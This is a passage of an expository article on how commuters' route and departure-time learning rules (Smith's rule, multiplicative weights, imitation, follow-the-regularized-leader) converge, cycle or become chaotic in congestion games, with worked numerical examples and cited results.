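where the sum runs over all pairs of routes between which drivers are moving. If drivers only ever move from slower to faster routes, every term f_ij (c_i − c_j) is positive, and Φ must fall for as long as anybody is moving. At 60/40 under Smith's rule, 2.4% of the drivers switch per day and save 4 minutes each, so Φ falls at 0.024 × 4 = 0.096 per day.

Φ has a lowest value, so it can't fall without limit. Traffic therefore approaches states in which nobody switches routes, and under Smith's rule those are exactly the Wardrop equilibria. If travel times rise with traffic, Φ is also bowl-shaped, so it has no local dips where traffic could get stuck. Φ is a Lyapunov function, meaning that it falls along every path until the system is at rest. Such a function rules out cycles and chaos, just as Rosenthal's potential rules out loops when drivers take turns.

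The argument still works if some drivers move to a slower route. If three routes take 10, 14 and 30 minutes and each carries a third of the traffic, the average is 18 minutes, so a BNN driver may leave the 10-minute route for the 14-minute one. But more drivers join the fastest route than leave it, and in general Φ falls under this dynamic at a rate proportional to the sum of the squares of the margins below the average, here 8² + 4² = 80. Sandholm's general form of the argument, from 2001, requires only that Σ c_i ẋ_i be negative whenever the split is changing. He calls this condition positive correlation, and all four dynamics satisfy it. A planner who doesn't know which of these rules drivers follow can still predict where they will end up if all routes are in use at the start.

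As with drivers who take turns, a falling potential doesn't always mean faster trips. In Braess's network, as drivers gradually shift to the zero-delay link, Φ falls from 1.25 to 1 while everyone's trip takes longer.

### Roads that delay each other

A potential exists only if routes affect each other symmetrically, meaning that an extra driver on route i delays the users of route j as much as an extra driver on j delays the users of i. Congestion games have this property because two routes affect each other only through the roads they share, and an extra car on a shared road adds the same delay whichever route it follows.

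Real junctions break the symmetry. Drivers on a side road have to wait for the traffic on the main road, but main-road drivers hardly notice them. Smith in 1979 and Stella Dafermos in 1980 looked for a weaker condition that would cover such cases, and found one in monotone costs. Costs are monotone if, for any two splits x and y,

Σ_i (y_i − x_i)(c_i(y) − c_i(x)) ≥ 0.

When some drivers switch routes and turn split x into split y, the condition requires that, on balance, the routes they joined become slower compared with the routes they left, which reduces the benefit of switching. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call games with this property stable games. Every congestion game whose travel times rise with traffic is one. If the inequality is strict by some margin, it still holds after small changes to the travel times, whereas a game with a potential usually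 no longer has one after even the slightest asymmetry is introduced.

Three roads are enough to show how stability can be lost. Suppose the traffic on each road has to give way to traffic from the next one round a circle, so that

c₁ = 10 + 12x₁ + s x₂, c₂ = 10 + 12x₂ + s x₃, c₃ = 10 + 12x₃ + s x₁.

The number s measures how much traffic on the neighbouring road delays a driver. An even split is always an equilibrium. If we shift the shares by z₁, z₂ and z₃, which must sum to zero, the sum in the monotonicity condition is (12 − s/2)(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²). Costs are therefore monotone if s is at most 24.

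Suppose drivers again follow Smith's rule with k at 1%. Close to the even split, the distance from equilibrium changes by about (s/2 − 12)% a day. With s = 18 it shrinks by 3% a day and traffic spirals in, but with s = 30 it grows by 3% a day and traffic spirals out, taking about 24 days for each turn. At this higher value of s, a split of 40/30/30 makes road 1 the fullest, but it takes only 23.8 minutes. Road 3 takes 25.6 minutes because its drivers have to wait for traffic from road 1, so drivers leave road 3 and road 1 doesn't empty. The even split is still the only equilibrium, but traffic that starts anywhere else circles among the three roads forever, even though no driver overreacts or uses old information.

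This road network is a Rock-Paper-Scissors game. When everyone is on road 1, road 2 is the fastest; when everyone is on road 2, road 3 is; and when everyone is on road 3, road 1 is. At exactly s = 24, the gain from a win equals the loss from a defeat, and the outcome depends on the revision rule. Sandholm's diagrams of this game show the replicator dynamic moving in closed loops around the equilibrium, while the Smith, BNN and best-response dynamics reach it.

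So monotone costs promise less than a potential does. With a potential, positive correlation is enough. For stable games, Hofbauer and Sandholm had to find a separate Lyapunov function for each dynamic. For best response it is the gap between the average travel time and the fastest route, which shrinks by at least 10% a day if drivers reconsider every ten days. For Smith's rule it is

V = ½ Σ_i Σ_j x_i ([c_i − c_j]₊)²,

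which adds up the squares of the savings that drivers are passing up.

Hofbauer and Sandholm also construct a rule that satisfies positive correlation but still cycles in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game. Players favour options that beat the average, but give an option very little weight while the one it defeats is doing well, so they join each option late. To exclude such behaviour, they add a further condition. In its simplest form, the weight drivers give a route depends only on how far that route beats the average. For rules that compare two routes, it is enough that the switch rate depends only on the time saved and the route joined. Both conditions seem mild for drivers, since a commuter has little apparent reason to avoid a good road because a third road is also good.

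### Choosing when to leave

The condition that fails in the three-road example also fails in William Vickrey's 1969 model of the morning commute, one of the most widely used models in transport economics. Everyone takes the same road through a single bottleneck and chooses only when to leave. A queue forms when cars arrive at the bottleneck faster than they can pass through it. Each traveller weighs time in the queue against arriving too early or too late. At equilibrium, nobody can do better by leaving at another time.

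The convergence argument for parallel roads does not carry over to departure times, because a driver who leaves at 7:30 delays people who leave after her and no one who left before. Lamotte and Geroliminis (2018) show the effect in *(In)stability of departure time choice with the bottleneck model*. If a few drivers move from 8:00 to 7:30 and the queue lasts throughout, everyone who leaves between those times waits a little longer. Drivers who leave around 7:30 or around 8:00, at the edges of this period, have the same small extra delay on average. The switch therefore makes 7:30 no worse compared with 8:00 and does not discourage others from following, whereas a switch between parallel roads discourages others because it slows the road that drivers join.

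That is the borderline case, in which only the delay matters. If losing a minute is worse later in the morning, the extra delay hurts the 8:00 drivers more, so the move has made 7:30 relatively more attractive. Lamotte and Geroliminis prove that the model is monotone if and only if the value of a minute at work never rises during the morning. Most people value a minute at work more after the working day starts than before. The standard model assumes this, so it isn't monotone.

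Departure times in this model fail to settle under several plausible adjustment rules. Ren-Yong Guo and colleagues proved in 2018 that its equilibrium is unstable under several rules, including Smith's, and Takamasa Iryo proved in 2019 that it is unstable under the replicator dynamic. Lamotte and Geroliminis simulated commuters who all wanted to arrive at the same time and followed Smith's rule once a day. About 2% of them changed their departure time each day, or 5% if they were twice as sensitive to savings. For some departure times, the difference between a good day and a bad day (the first and ninth deciles of travel time) was as much as 26 minutes in the first case and 32 in the second. As Lamotte and Geroliminis acknowledge, the simulation doesn't isolate the cause of these swings, because overreaction by drivers who revise in daily steps could also produce them.

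Real traffic looks much more stable than the model predicts. In *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026) cite four empirical studies that found fairly stable patterns from day to day, after allowing for weekdays, seasons and accidents. Bar-Gera and colleagues suspected that the model is wrong because it treats all travellers as identical. At its equilibrium, everyone is indifferent between all the departure times in the rush hour, so no one has a reason to keep the same one. If travellers differ, each can have one departure time that is strictly best for her.

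In Bar-Gera and colleagues' version, travellers' preferences vary continuously, from hardly minding being early but hating being late to the opposite. In one example, a minute of earliness is as bad as 0.01 to 0.91 minutes of queueing, depending on the traveller, and a minute of lateness is as bad as 1.2 to 3 minutes. With 600 travellers and a bottleneck that passes 300 an hour, the queue begins about 95 minutes before everyone's preferred arrival time and ends about 25 minutes after it. They prove that there is always exactly one equilibrium, in which people travel in the order of their preferences.

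They then disturb the queue slightly and let travellers adjust under two restrictions that should help it return to equilibrium. Each traveller responds only to whether arriving slightly earlier or later would have been better for her, and the order of departure never changes. No adjustment rule of this kind brings the queue back to equilibrium, however small the disturbance and whether reactions are strong or weak, even if the rule is designed for that particular disturbance.

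The proof uses the moment when the queue deviates most from its equilibrium length. Suppose the queue is too long at that moment. Just before it, the queue is growing faster than at equilibrium, so a traveller who arrives then would gain by arriving a little earlier. She and her neighbours in the queue therefore leave home earlier the next day. Since their order is unchanged and the bottleneck is no faster, they all arrive at the same time as before, after a longer wait. If the queue is too short, people leave later and it gets shorter still. Either way, the largest deviation never shrinks.

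Variety among travellers is therefore not enough to ensure stability. The theorem doesn't cover people who compare all departure times or who overtake one another, and it doesn't give the size of the deviations. In simulations by Lamotte and Geroliminis, however, when preferred arrival times varied with a standard deviation of 24 minutes, fewer than 1% of drivers changed their departure time on a given day after the first month. The gap between good and bad days fell to about 4 minutes, too little to notice among the ordinary variations in traffic.

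Another possible explanation is that people ignore small savings. Models with this assumption do settle, though sometimes far from equilibrium. The mismatch between the model and real traffic is still unexplained, which is a reason for caution about route choice too. Convergence in route choice depends on congestion on parallel roads discouraging newcomers, and equally sensible drivers won't settle where congestion doesn't have this effect.

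### Small steps and current information

Even on networks with a potential, the argument relies on a continuous flow of drivers. A large group that moves all at once can raise the potential, as the ten drivers did. On the example network, if a share m of all drivers moves together from road 1 to road 2, the potential changes by

−40(x − ½)m + 20m².

The second term comes from the switching drivers' own effect on travel times. The differential equation omits it because only an infinitesimal share of the drivers switches at any instant. From a 60/40 split, however, the potential rises if more than 20% of the drivers switch at once.

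*Distributed Learning of Equilibria in a Routing Game* (Barth, Cohen and colleagues, 2008) studies drivers who shift their route probabilities by a small step after every trip. As the step size goes to zero, their behaviour follows a differential equation. For a fixed step size, the paper bounds the drivers' deviation from this smooth path in some cases. The bound is proportional to the step size but grows exponentially with time, so it keeps drivers near the path only for a while and doesn't guarantee where they end up.

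The argument also assumes that drivers respond to current travel times. The potential falls at a rate equal to the flow of drivers switching roads times the current difference in travel time between the two roads. If drivers respond to travel times from some days ago, the road they are joining may already have become the slower one, and their switching then raises the potential.

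## Overshooting when everyone revises daily

When commuters all choose their routes overnight, they respond to the same travel times, and their combined switching can push traffic past the equilibrium. Whether traffic then settles depends on how strongly they react to each day's travel times.

### Reacting in proportion to the delay

Take the simplest possible rule on the example network. For every minute by which road 1 was slower today, a share k of all drivers leaves it tomorrow, and if road 1 was faster, drivers join it at the same rate. Road 1 is slower by 40(x − ½) minutes, so its share tomorrow is

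x′ = x − 40k(x − ½).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

x′ − ½ = (1 − 40k)(x − ½).

Each day's deviation from the even split is the previous day's deviation multiplied by 1 − 40k. The table shows the percentage of drivers on road 1 each day, starting from a 60/40 split.

| k | Multiplier | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 60 | 52 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 | smooth approach |
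| 0.04 | −0.6 | 60 | 44 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 51.3 | damped swings |
| 0.05 | −1 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | permanent two-day cycle |
| 0.06 | −1.4 | 60 | 36 | 69.6 | 22.6 | 88.4 | growing swings |

In the last row, the rule gives a negative share on day 5. A share can't fall below zero, so all the drivers leave the road. From then on, everyone changes roads every day, and every trip takes 30 minutes.

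The ideal value is k = 0.025, which makes the multiplier zero and brings traffic to equilibrium overnight. At twice that value, k = 0.05, traffic cycles permanently. Reacting too weakly does much less harm. At k = 0.005, traffic still loses a fifth of its imbalance every day. Smith's rule at 1% per minute produces about the same reaction near equilibrium, because only drivers on the slower road, half of the total, consider switching. Traffic would settle even if everyone applied the rule once a day.

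### The multiplicative weights map

Under the linear rule, the cycle at k = 0.05 is exactly as wide as the initial deviation in traffic, and at any higher k the swings grow until they hit the limits of 0 and 100%. Multiplicative weights is more sensible because a driver who rarely uses a road can't become much less likely to use it.

Under this rule a driver multiplies her probability of taking each road by e^(−λc), where c is the road's latest travel time and λ is the learning rate. She then rescales the two numbers so that they add up to 1. (Computer scientists usually write the factor as (1 − ε)^c, which is the same thing with λ = ln(1/(1 − ε)).) If a large population shares the same probabilities, the share of traffic on road 1 equals the probability x, and

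x′ = x e^(−λc₁) / (x e^(−λc₁) + (1 − x) e^(−λc₂)) = x / (x + (1 − x) e^(λ(c₁ − c₂))).

When travel times rise linearly with traffic, the gap c₁ − c₂ equals G(x − b). Here b is road 1's share at equilibrium, and G is the number of minutes by which the gap changes if all traffic moves from road 2 to road 1. Writing a for λG, we get

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))).

The number a is the effective step. On the example network G = 40 and b = ½, so a = 40λ.

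The map looks simpler in terms of odds. If ℓ is the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x), one day of learning just subtracts a number from it:

ℓ′ = ℓ − a(x − b).

Near equilibrium, a small change d in the share changes ℓ by d/(b(1 − b)). The subtraction therefore turns a deviation d into (1 − ab(1 − b))d. This multiplier plays the part that 1 − 40k played in the linear rule, and the equilibrium is stable as long as it stays above −1, which means

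a < 2/(b(1 − b)).

The threshold is 8 when the equilibrium splits traffic evenly and about 9.5 when it splits traffic 70/30. With an even split, traffic approaches equilibrium smoothly if a is below 4 and in shrinking swings if a is between 4 and 8. On the example network, a = 8 corresponds to a learning rate of 0.2 per minute. At that rate, a driver who had no preference and then found road 1 five minutes slower would take road 1 the next day with probability 27%.

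The multiplier only describes what happens close to equilibrium. *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2018) presents as a conjecture the claim that, below the threshold, equilibrium attracts every starting split. Two years later, Chotibut and colleagues stated this as a theorem for every start with some traffic on both roads.

### The two-day cycle

When a = 10, the even split is still an equilibrium, but the multiplier is −1.5, so any small deviation from it changes sign and grows by 50% each day.

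The oscillation stops growing when the daily correction exactly inverts the odds. The log odds then go from ℓ to −ℓ, which requires 2ℓ = a(x − ½). At a = 10, this gives x ≈ 85.5%. The log odds are 1.78 and the correction is 10 × 0.355 = 3.55, so the next day's log odds are −1.78, a share of 14.5%. A day later the share is back at 85.5%. Drivers on the crowded road need 27 minutes, and those on the other road need 13. The average trip takes about 25 minutes, compared with 20 under an even split.

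| Effective step a | Learning rate per minute | Share on road 1, alternating | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 50% (settles) | 20 min |
| 9 | 0.225 | 78% and 22% | 23.0 min |
| 10 | 0.25 | 85.5% and 14.5% | 25.0 min |
| 12 | 0.3 | 93% and 7% | 27.4 min |
| 16 | 0.4 | 98% and 2% | 29.2 min |

The swings widen quickly just past the threshold, because their width grows with the square root of the distance from it. A learning rate 1% above the threshold makes each road's share of traffic alternate between 59% and 41%. At the highest learning rate in the table, nearly everyone changes roads every day, like the ten drivers who all respond at once.

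In 2017, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* that this learning rule can cycle even with two players and two roads. In their example, the travel time on each road is half the number of players on it, and the players learn so fast that a is again 10. If both start with the same probability, then from almost every start their probabilities end up alternating between the same 14.5% and 85.5%. The equal start matters because if the two players start out preferring different roads strongly enough, each keeps her own, which is also an equilibrium. A large population that shares one probability can't separate in this way, so it ends up in the cycle from almost every starting split.

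On two identical roads, traffic always ends at equilibrium or in a two-day cycle, however large a is. Chotibut and colleagues prove this by swapping the names of the roads every night. Under the log-odds rule, if the split repeats after two days, one road's shares on those days must add up to 1. With swapped names, every two-day cycle therefore looks constant; for example, a cycle between 85.5% and 14.5% becomes a steady 85.5%. This leaves no two-day cycles under the swapped names. Oleksandr Sharkovsky proved in 1964 that a continuous map of an interval with a cycle of any length above one also has a cycle of length two. So there are no cycles of any other length either, and every path settles to a constant split, which is either equilibrium or a two-day cycle under the original names.

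### What became of the potential

The example network still has the potential 15 + 20(x − ½)², and a driver on the crowded road would still save time by being the only one to switch. In the cycle at a = 10, however, 71% of all drivers change roads overnight. If they switched one after another, the first half of them would lower the potential from 17.5 to 15, and the second half would raise it back to 17.5. The potential is therefore the same every day, and traffic gets no closer to equilibrium.

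In a continuous flow, drivers stop switching when the advantage is gone, but drivers who revise daily act on one reading of that advantage until the next day. A group that leaves road 1 all at once lowers the potential only if its share of all drivers is less than twice the amount by which road 1's share exceeds ½. The linear rule meets that condition exactly when k is below 0.05. Chotibut and colleagues point out that an update following the slope of the potential in small steps would reach the potential's lowest point, but that the steps are too long when a is large. Palaiopanos and colleagues show that a close variant of the rule, which multiplies probabilities by 1 − εc instead of (1 − ε)^c, always lowers the potential.

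### Unequal roads and chaos

Suppose engineers widen road 1 and narrow road 2, so that road 1 takes 10 + 12x minutes and road 2 takes 10 + 28(1 − x). The gap is now 40(x − 0.7), which is as steep as before, but the equilibrium is a 70/30 split, where both roads take 18.4 minutes.

The equilibrium becomes unstable at a ≈ 9.5, and a two-day cycle replaces it. At a = 12, road 1 carries 94% of the drivers one day and 46% the next. Just below a = 13 this cycle also becomes unstable, and a four-day cycle replaces it. Such a change to a cycle twice as long is called a period doubling. Identical roads go through only one, from a constant split to the two-day cycle. For a 70/30 equilibrium, Chotibut and colleagues plot the progression from a constant split to a two-day cycle, a four-day cycle and then irregular swings that never repeat.

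To prove that chaos is unavoidable, Chotibut and colleagues look for a cycle of three days. Under the log-odds rule, the log odds fall over three days by a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3b), where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are road 1's shares of the traffic on those days. So road 1 ends up with more traffic than it started with exactly when the three shares add up to less than 3b, which here is 2.1.

When a = 30 and road 1 starts with 80% of the traffic, it carries 17% the next day and almost 100% the day after. These three shares add up to 1.97, which is less than three times the equilibrium share of 0.7, so the share on the following day must be higher than 80%. It is 99.6%. If the share instead starts just above 70%, it overshoots the equilibrium each day and is below 70% three days later. The share after three days changes continuously with the starting share, so some start between 70% and 80% must return to exactly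 the same share after three days. That start is about 76%, and from there the share on road 1 cycles through 76%, 34% and almost 100%.

The argument depends on the roads being unequal. When a is very large, a start above b leaves road 1 nearly empty the next day and nearly full the day after, so the three shares add up to about x + 0 + 1. This sum is below 3b only if x is below 3b − 1, which is possible for a start above b only if b is above ½. (If b is below ½, we can swap the roads.) How large a must be for the argument to work depends on how unequal the roads are. For a 70/30 equilibrium, a = 18 is enough. For 51/49, a must be about 350, more than forty times the threshold at which the equilibrium loses its stability. Traffic on two nearly identical roads is therefore chaotic in theory, but at any plausible reaction strength for a commuter it will look like traffic on identical roads.

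Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval with a three-day cycle has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points, which they called a scrambled set. The traffic histories from any two starting splits in this set come arbitrarily close together infinitely often, but also separate by more than some fixed distance infinitely often. This behavior is called Li–Yorke chaos. Even if two such histories agree to ten decimal places today, they may not agree next month.

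Chotibut and colleagues describe a second, more tangible sense in which traffic is unpredictable. Each day can be labelled by whether road 1 is overused, road 2 is overused or the split is roughly balanced. If traffic settled, every day would eventually be labelled balanced. In the chaotic regime, the number of different n-day sequences of labels that can occur grows exponentially with n.

These theorems prove that chaotic histories exist, but not that a typical start leads to one. For example, a small deviation from the three-day cycle at a = 30 grows about 25-fold every three days, so we would never see real traffic follow the cycle. The scrambled set could likewise be so thin that a randomly chosen start would never fall in it.

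Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, show that this does happen. If the equilibrium share is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, a cycle of n days attracts almost every start. On the 70/30 network, that is a ten-day cycle. The scrambled set and the cycles of all other lengths still exist, but almost no start leads to them. At more moderate values of a, they find nearly every behavior such a map can have. Near a = 31 and b = 0.375, a typical start leads to permanent irregular swings. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, traffic ends up in either a four-day or a six-day cycle, depending on the first day's split.

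The chaos theorem therefore does not predict erratic traffic on every unequal pair of roads. Long regular cycles are among the other possibilities. Where traffic does swing irregularly, Bielawski and colleagues find that almost all starting splits within some range lead to the same long-run frequency for each split, so a planner could work out average travel times without being able to predict any single day's traffic.

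### Correct on average, and slow

In each cycle so far, the shares average 70%, the equilibrium share, whether they alternate between 94% and 46% or rotate through 76%, 34% and 100%. Chotibut and colleagues prove in a few lines that the long-run average split always equals the equilibrium.

The proof adds up the log-odds rule over n days, which shows that the daily deviations x − b sum to the total fall in ℓ divided by a. Above equilibrium ℓ falls by at most a(1 − b) in a day, and below equilibrium it rises by at most ab, so after an initial period it stays inside a band of width a. From then on, the deviations over any stretch of days add up to at most 1 in either direction, and the average share over n days is within 1/n of equilibrium. Over 100 days, that is within one percentage point, however much the share swings from day to day.

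The same sum shows that the average time gap between the roads tends to zero even if travel times don't rise linearly, although the average share may then differ from the equilibrium share.

The swings lengthen the average trip in proportion to their variance, the average of (x − b)². On both the 70/30 network and the example network, the average trip takes the equilibrium time plus 40 × the variance, in minutes. Averaged over days, each road takes exactly the equilibrium time, so the extra minutes are also the drivers' regret. At a = 10 on identical roads, the variance is 0.126 and the regret is 5 minutes a day. At a = 12 on the 70/30 network, trips average 20.6 minutes instead of the equilibrium 18.4.

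Chotibut and colleagues give a general formula for two roads whose travel times are proportional to traffic. Average travel time divided by the best possible is 1 + variance/(b(1 − b)). At a = 10 on identical roads, this ratio is 1.5. In the example network it is 1.25 at a = 10 and can never exceed 1.5, because 10 minutes of each trip don't depend on traffic.

The long-run loss is zero below the threshold and at first grows in proportion to the excess above it, so a planner who watched only average travel times would see nothing unusual until the network had already stopped settling.

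### More traffic makes the same drivers overreact

A learning rate low enough to prevent overshooting at one level of demand can be too high when demand grows, because a is the learning rate multiplied by G, and G grows with demand. If twice as many people use the example network and delays are proportional to the number of cars, each road takes 10 + 40 × (its share of drivers) minutes. The same 60/40 split now produces a gap of 8 minutes instead of 4, and drivers with an unchanged learning rate react twice as strongly.

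Suppose the learning rate is 0.15 per minute. At the original demand, a is 6 and traffic settles. With a third more traffic, a reaches 8, the highest value at which traffic still settles. At double the original demand, a is 12 and the split alternates between 93% and 7%. The average trip takes about 45 minutes, compared with 30 under an even split. Chotibut and colleagues call the demand at which the oscillation starts the carrying capacity of the network. Every learning rate, however small, has a carrying capacity, because enough extra traffic always pushes a past 8.

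The capacity is easier to exceed when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. Piliouras and colleagues study two identical roads whose travel time rises as the p-th power of traffic, and find that the highest safe learning rate falls as demand to the power p rises. Traffic engineers often use p = 4, in which case 20% more traffic roughly doubles the effective step.

Piliouras and colleagues also show that traffic reaches equilibrium fastest when drivers learn at half the rate at which cycles begin. They argue that drivers could find this ideal rate only if they knew the total demand and the exact shape of the travel times. This is a good reason not to expect the ideal rate, but a weaker reason to doubt that drivers learn at a safe one, because the safe range is wide. A population that learns at a tenth of the threshold rate still removes a fifth of any imbalance each day, and even with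 p = 4, demand could rise 78% before traffic began to cycle.

Another way to stop the swings is to let the learning rate shrink as drivers gain experience, as in the standard guarantees of vanishing regret. On the example network, if the learning rate on day n is 1/√n per minute, a drops below 8 after 25 days and the swings begin to die out. If the time gap is ten times as steep, this takes 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. Chotibut and colleagues note that when demand is large, such guarantees may take effect only after an impractically long time. They add that if demand grows like √n while the learning rate shrinks like 1/√n, a never falls and traffic can stay chaotic forever. A city's demand would have to grow tenfold between the end of year 1 and the end of year 100, which is possible, but few road networks would stay the same for that long.

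Laboratory games give only a rough idea of how strongly people react. Chotibut and colleagues cite experiments by Teck-Hua Ho and Colin Camerer, who fitted a learning model that includes multiplicative weights as a special case. In one coordination game the estimated sensitivity was 6.8, and when the model allowed for two types of player it was 18.0 for one type and 3.0 for the other. The usual regret guarantees assume values near zero. But these sensitivities are per unit of payoff in that game, so we can't convert them into a reaction per minute of delay or use them to tell whether commuters fall above or below 8.

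The instability also occurs with more than two roads and with a finite number of drivers. Chotibut and colleagues extend their chaos results to any number of parallel roads, polynomial travel times, large finite populations and populations whose members learn at different rates. Palaiopanos and colleagues had already shown for finite games that, for any learning rate and any number of players, there is a congestion game in which some starting points lead to chaos.

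## Which changes to the learning rule remove the cycles

The cycles and chaos described so far come mostly from one rule, multiplicative weights, in a population where everyone reacts equally strongly. Real drivers may evaluate routes differently, copy each other or react less as they gain experience, and some will react more strongly than others. Any of these changes might bring traffic back to equilibrium.

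Under any rule where all drivers revise once a day and respond smoothly to yesterday's travel times, small deviations from equilibrium behave as they do under the linear rule. On the example network, they grow if each minute of difference in travel time between the roads moves more than 5% of all drivers. Multiplicative weights reaches this limit at a = 8. Rules differ in whether they can exceed the limit and in what traffic does when they exceed it.

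### Other ways of keeping score

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family called follow-the-regularized-leader. A driver adds up each road's travel times over all past days and then chooses the probability x of taking road 1 that minimises

λ × (total time so far if she had always used probability x) + r(x).

The first term alone would send her to whichever road has the lower total. The penalty r, called the regularizer, gets very steep near 0 and 1 and so keeps her from betting everything on one road. Setting the derivative to zero gives the daily update

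r′(x′) = r′(x) − a(x − b).

With the penalty x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), r′ is the log odds and the rule is multiplicative weights.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) studies the whole family of follow-the-regularized-leader rules on two roads whose travel times are proportional to traffic, and most of the earlier results still hold. The equilibrium is stable for a below 2r″(b), which is the general limit written in terms of the penalty. With another common penalty, −ln x − ln(1 − x), the threshold on identical roads is 16 instead of 8, but only because the same a now produces half the reaction. Identical roads still lead to two-day cycles at large a. On unequal roads, a large enough a always creates a three-day cycle, and therefore chaos. The long-run average share is still exactly the equilibrium share.

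Under multiplicative weights with linear travel times, a stable equilibrium attracts every starting split with some traffic on both roads, but Bielawski and colleagues construct a penalty for which this fails. In their example, the equilibrium puts 61% of drivers on road 1, and a is 3.25, just below the threshold of 3.28. Small disturbances therefore die out, yet the researchers prove that the same game also has chaotic histories. In simulations with this kind of penalty, one starting split led to the equilibrium, while another led to a two-day cycle or to irregular swings, depending on a. A planner who tested such a network only with small changes in traffic would wrongly conclude that it always settles.

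Their proofs exclude the simplest penalty, x² + (1 − x)², because its slope stays finite at 0 and 1. This penalty gives the linear rule described earlier, which computer scientists call projected gradient descent because it steps down the slope of the potential and cuts the share off at 0 and 100%. With linear travel times, the rule multiplies each deviation from equilibrium by a constant between the cut-offs, so it can't be chaotic there. Piliouras and colleagues get chaos by using a travel time that rises more steeply above a threshold. If their unit of time is an hour, road 2 always takes 40 minutes. Road 1 takes 40x minutes until it carries 70% of the drivers, and each percentage point above that adds three minutes. At equilibrium, 74% of the drivers use road 1.

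Suppose one sixtieth of all drivers move for each minute of difference, and start with 10% on road 1.

| Day | Share on road 1 | Time on road 1 | Time on road 2 | Drivers who move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4 min | 40 min | 60% join road 1 |
| 2 | 70% | 28 min | 40 min | 20% join road 1 |
| 3 | 90% | 88 min | 40 min | 80% leave road 1 |

On day 4 the share is back at 10%. A three-day cycle implies chaos, so steep penalties near 0 and 1 are not the cause. Both roads average 40 minutes over the cycle, but the average trip takes about 50 minutes. Road 1's average share is 57%, well below the equilibrium share of 74%. If drivers reacted less than 40% as strongly, every starting share would lead to equilibrium.

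### Three daily versions of the replicator dynamic

The replicator dynamic converges on two parallel roads, but it describes continuous adjustment. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare three rules that all turn into it as the time step shrinks to zero. One is multiplicative weights. Another is the imitation rule in which a driver copies someone on a faster road with a probability proportional to the saving. Applied once a day to the whole population, it gives

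x′ = x − a x(1 − x)(x − b).

The third comes from biology, where each type grows in proportion to its number of offspring. In road terms, drivers multiply each road's weight by 1 + λ × (minutes saved compared with a road that carries everyone) and then rescale. This growth rule gives

x′ = x − a x(1 − x)(x − b) / (1 + a x(1 − x)).

The table shows the percentage of drivers on road 1 of the example network at a = 10, starting from 60/40.

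| Day | Growth rule | Imitation | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 52.9 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 68.3 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 50.2 | 28.7 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 50.1 | 72.3 | 81.0 |
| Long run | 50 | 72.4 and 27.6 | 85.5 and 14.5 |

The growth rule settles for every a because its correction is the deviation x − b multiplied by a x(1 − x)/(1 + a x(1 − x)), which is always less than 1, so traffic gets closer to equilibrium every day and never crosses it. The denominator comes from dividing by a total weight that grows with the step. When a is small, the denominator is almost 1 and the three rules differ only by terms of order a², which vanish in the continuous limit, but at a = 10 these terms determine whether traffic settles.

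Imitation and multiplicative weights both lose stability at a = 2/(b(1 − b)). Imitation also has an upper limit on a, above which its formula can produce negative shares or shares above 100%. With a 70/30 equilibrium, that limit is about 8.2 and instability would begin only at 9.5, so imitation always settles. The same is true whenever the equilibrium gives one road more than two thirds of the traffic. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that imitation becomes chaotic at large steps if road 1's equilibrium share is between about 44% and 56%. Under multiplicative weights, by contrast, chaos is impossible with an exactly even split and requires a very large step with a nearly even one. With an equilibrium share of 45%, three-day cycles appear at a ≈ 12.5 under imitation and at a ≈ 55.5 under multiplicative weights.

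Under imitation, the long-run average also misses the equilibrium. At b = 45% and a = 10, traffic on road 1 alternates between about 22% and 62%, which averages 42%. If the travel-time gap between the roads changes as steeply with traffic as on the example network, road 1 is 1.2 minutes faster on average, and a driver could gain by always taking it. Multiplicative weights avoids this bias because it keeps a running total of all past travel times, whereas imitators compare only yesterday's.

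Taken literally, the imitation story makes the instability hard to reach. Suppose each driver meets one other driver a day and copies that driver's route with a chance proportional to the saving. The largest possible saving on the example network is 20 minutes, so the chance can be at most 5% per minute saved, which keeps a at or below 2. Reaching a = 8 would take a 20% chance per minute saved, so drivers would be certain to copy whenever they could save five minutes or more.

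### Any equilibrium can be made chaotic

Imitation that settles on unequal roads can become chaotic when drivers are more ready to leave one road than the other. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) prove in *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons* that, for any equilibrium split, some pair of sensitivities, one for leaving each road, makes daily imitation chaotic at a large enough step. On equal roads, any imitation rule that treats the two roads alike becomes chaotic at some step size.

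They also prove that chaos is possible under rules of direct comparison, like Smith's, in which a driver considers the other road without having to meet someone who uses it. For every equilibrium there is a chaotic rule of this kind, but this does not mean that every such rule is chaotic. The rules they construct are strange, and they concede that such rules may be artificial. In one example, 20% of drivers use road 1 at equilibrium. When road 1 carries 25% and is slightly slower than the other road, all its drivers leave, but when it carries 40% and is much slower, only a quarter of them leave. Under this rule, road 1's share of traffic can cycle through 35%, 21% and 16% every three days.

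Smith's own rule, in which the chance of switching is proportional to the saving, is much more stable. On the example network it becomes unstable when more than 10% of the drivers on the slower road switch per minute of difference. For the chance of switching to stay proportional up to a saving of 20 minutes, it can't exceed 5% per minute. At that rate traffic overshoots but still settles, unless everyone starts on the same road. A 60/40 split becomes 48/52 the next day and almost exactly even the day after. Both comparison rules therefore damp the swings as long as drivers scale their reactions to the largest savings they might see, but not if modest savings already make them certain to switch.

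### Steeper travel times

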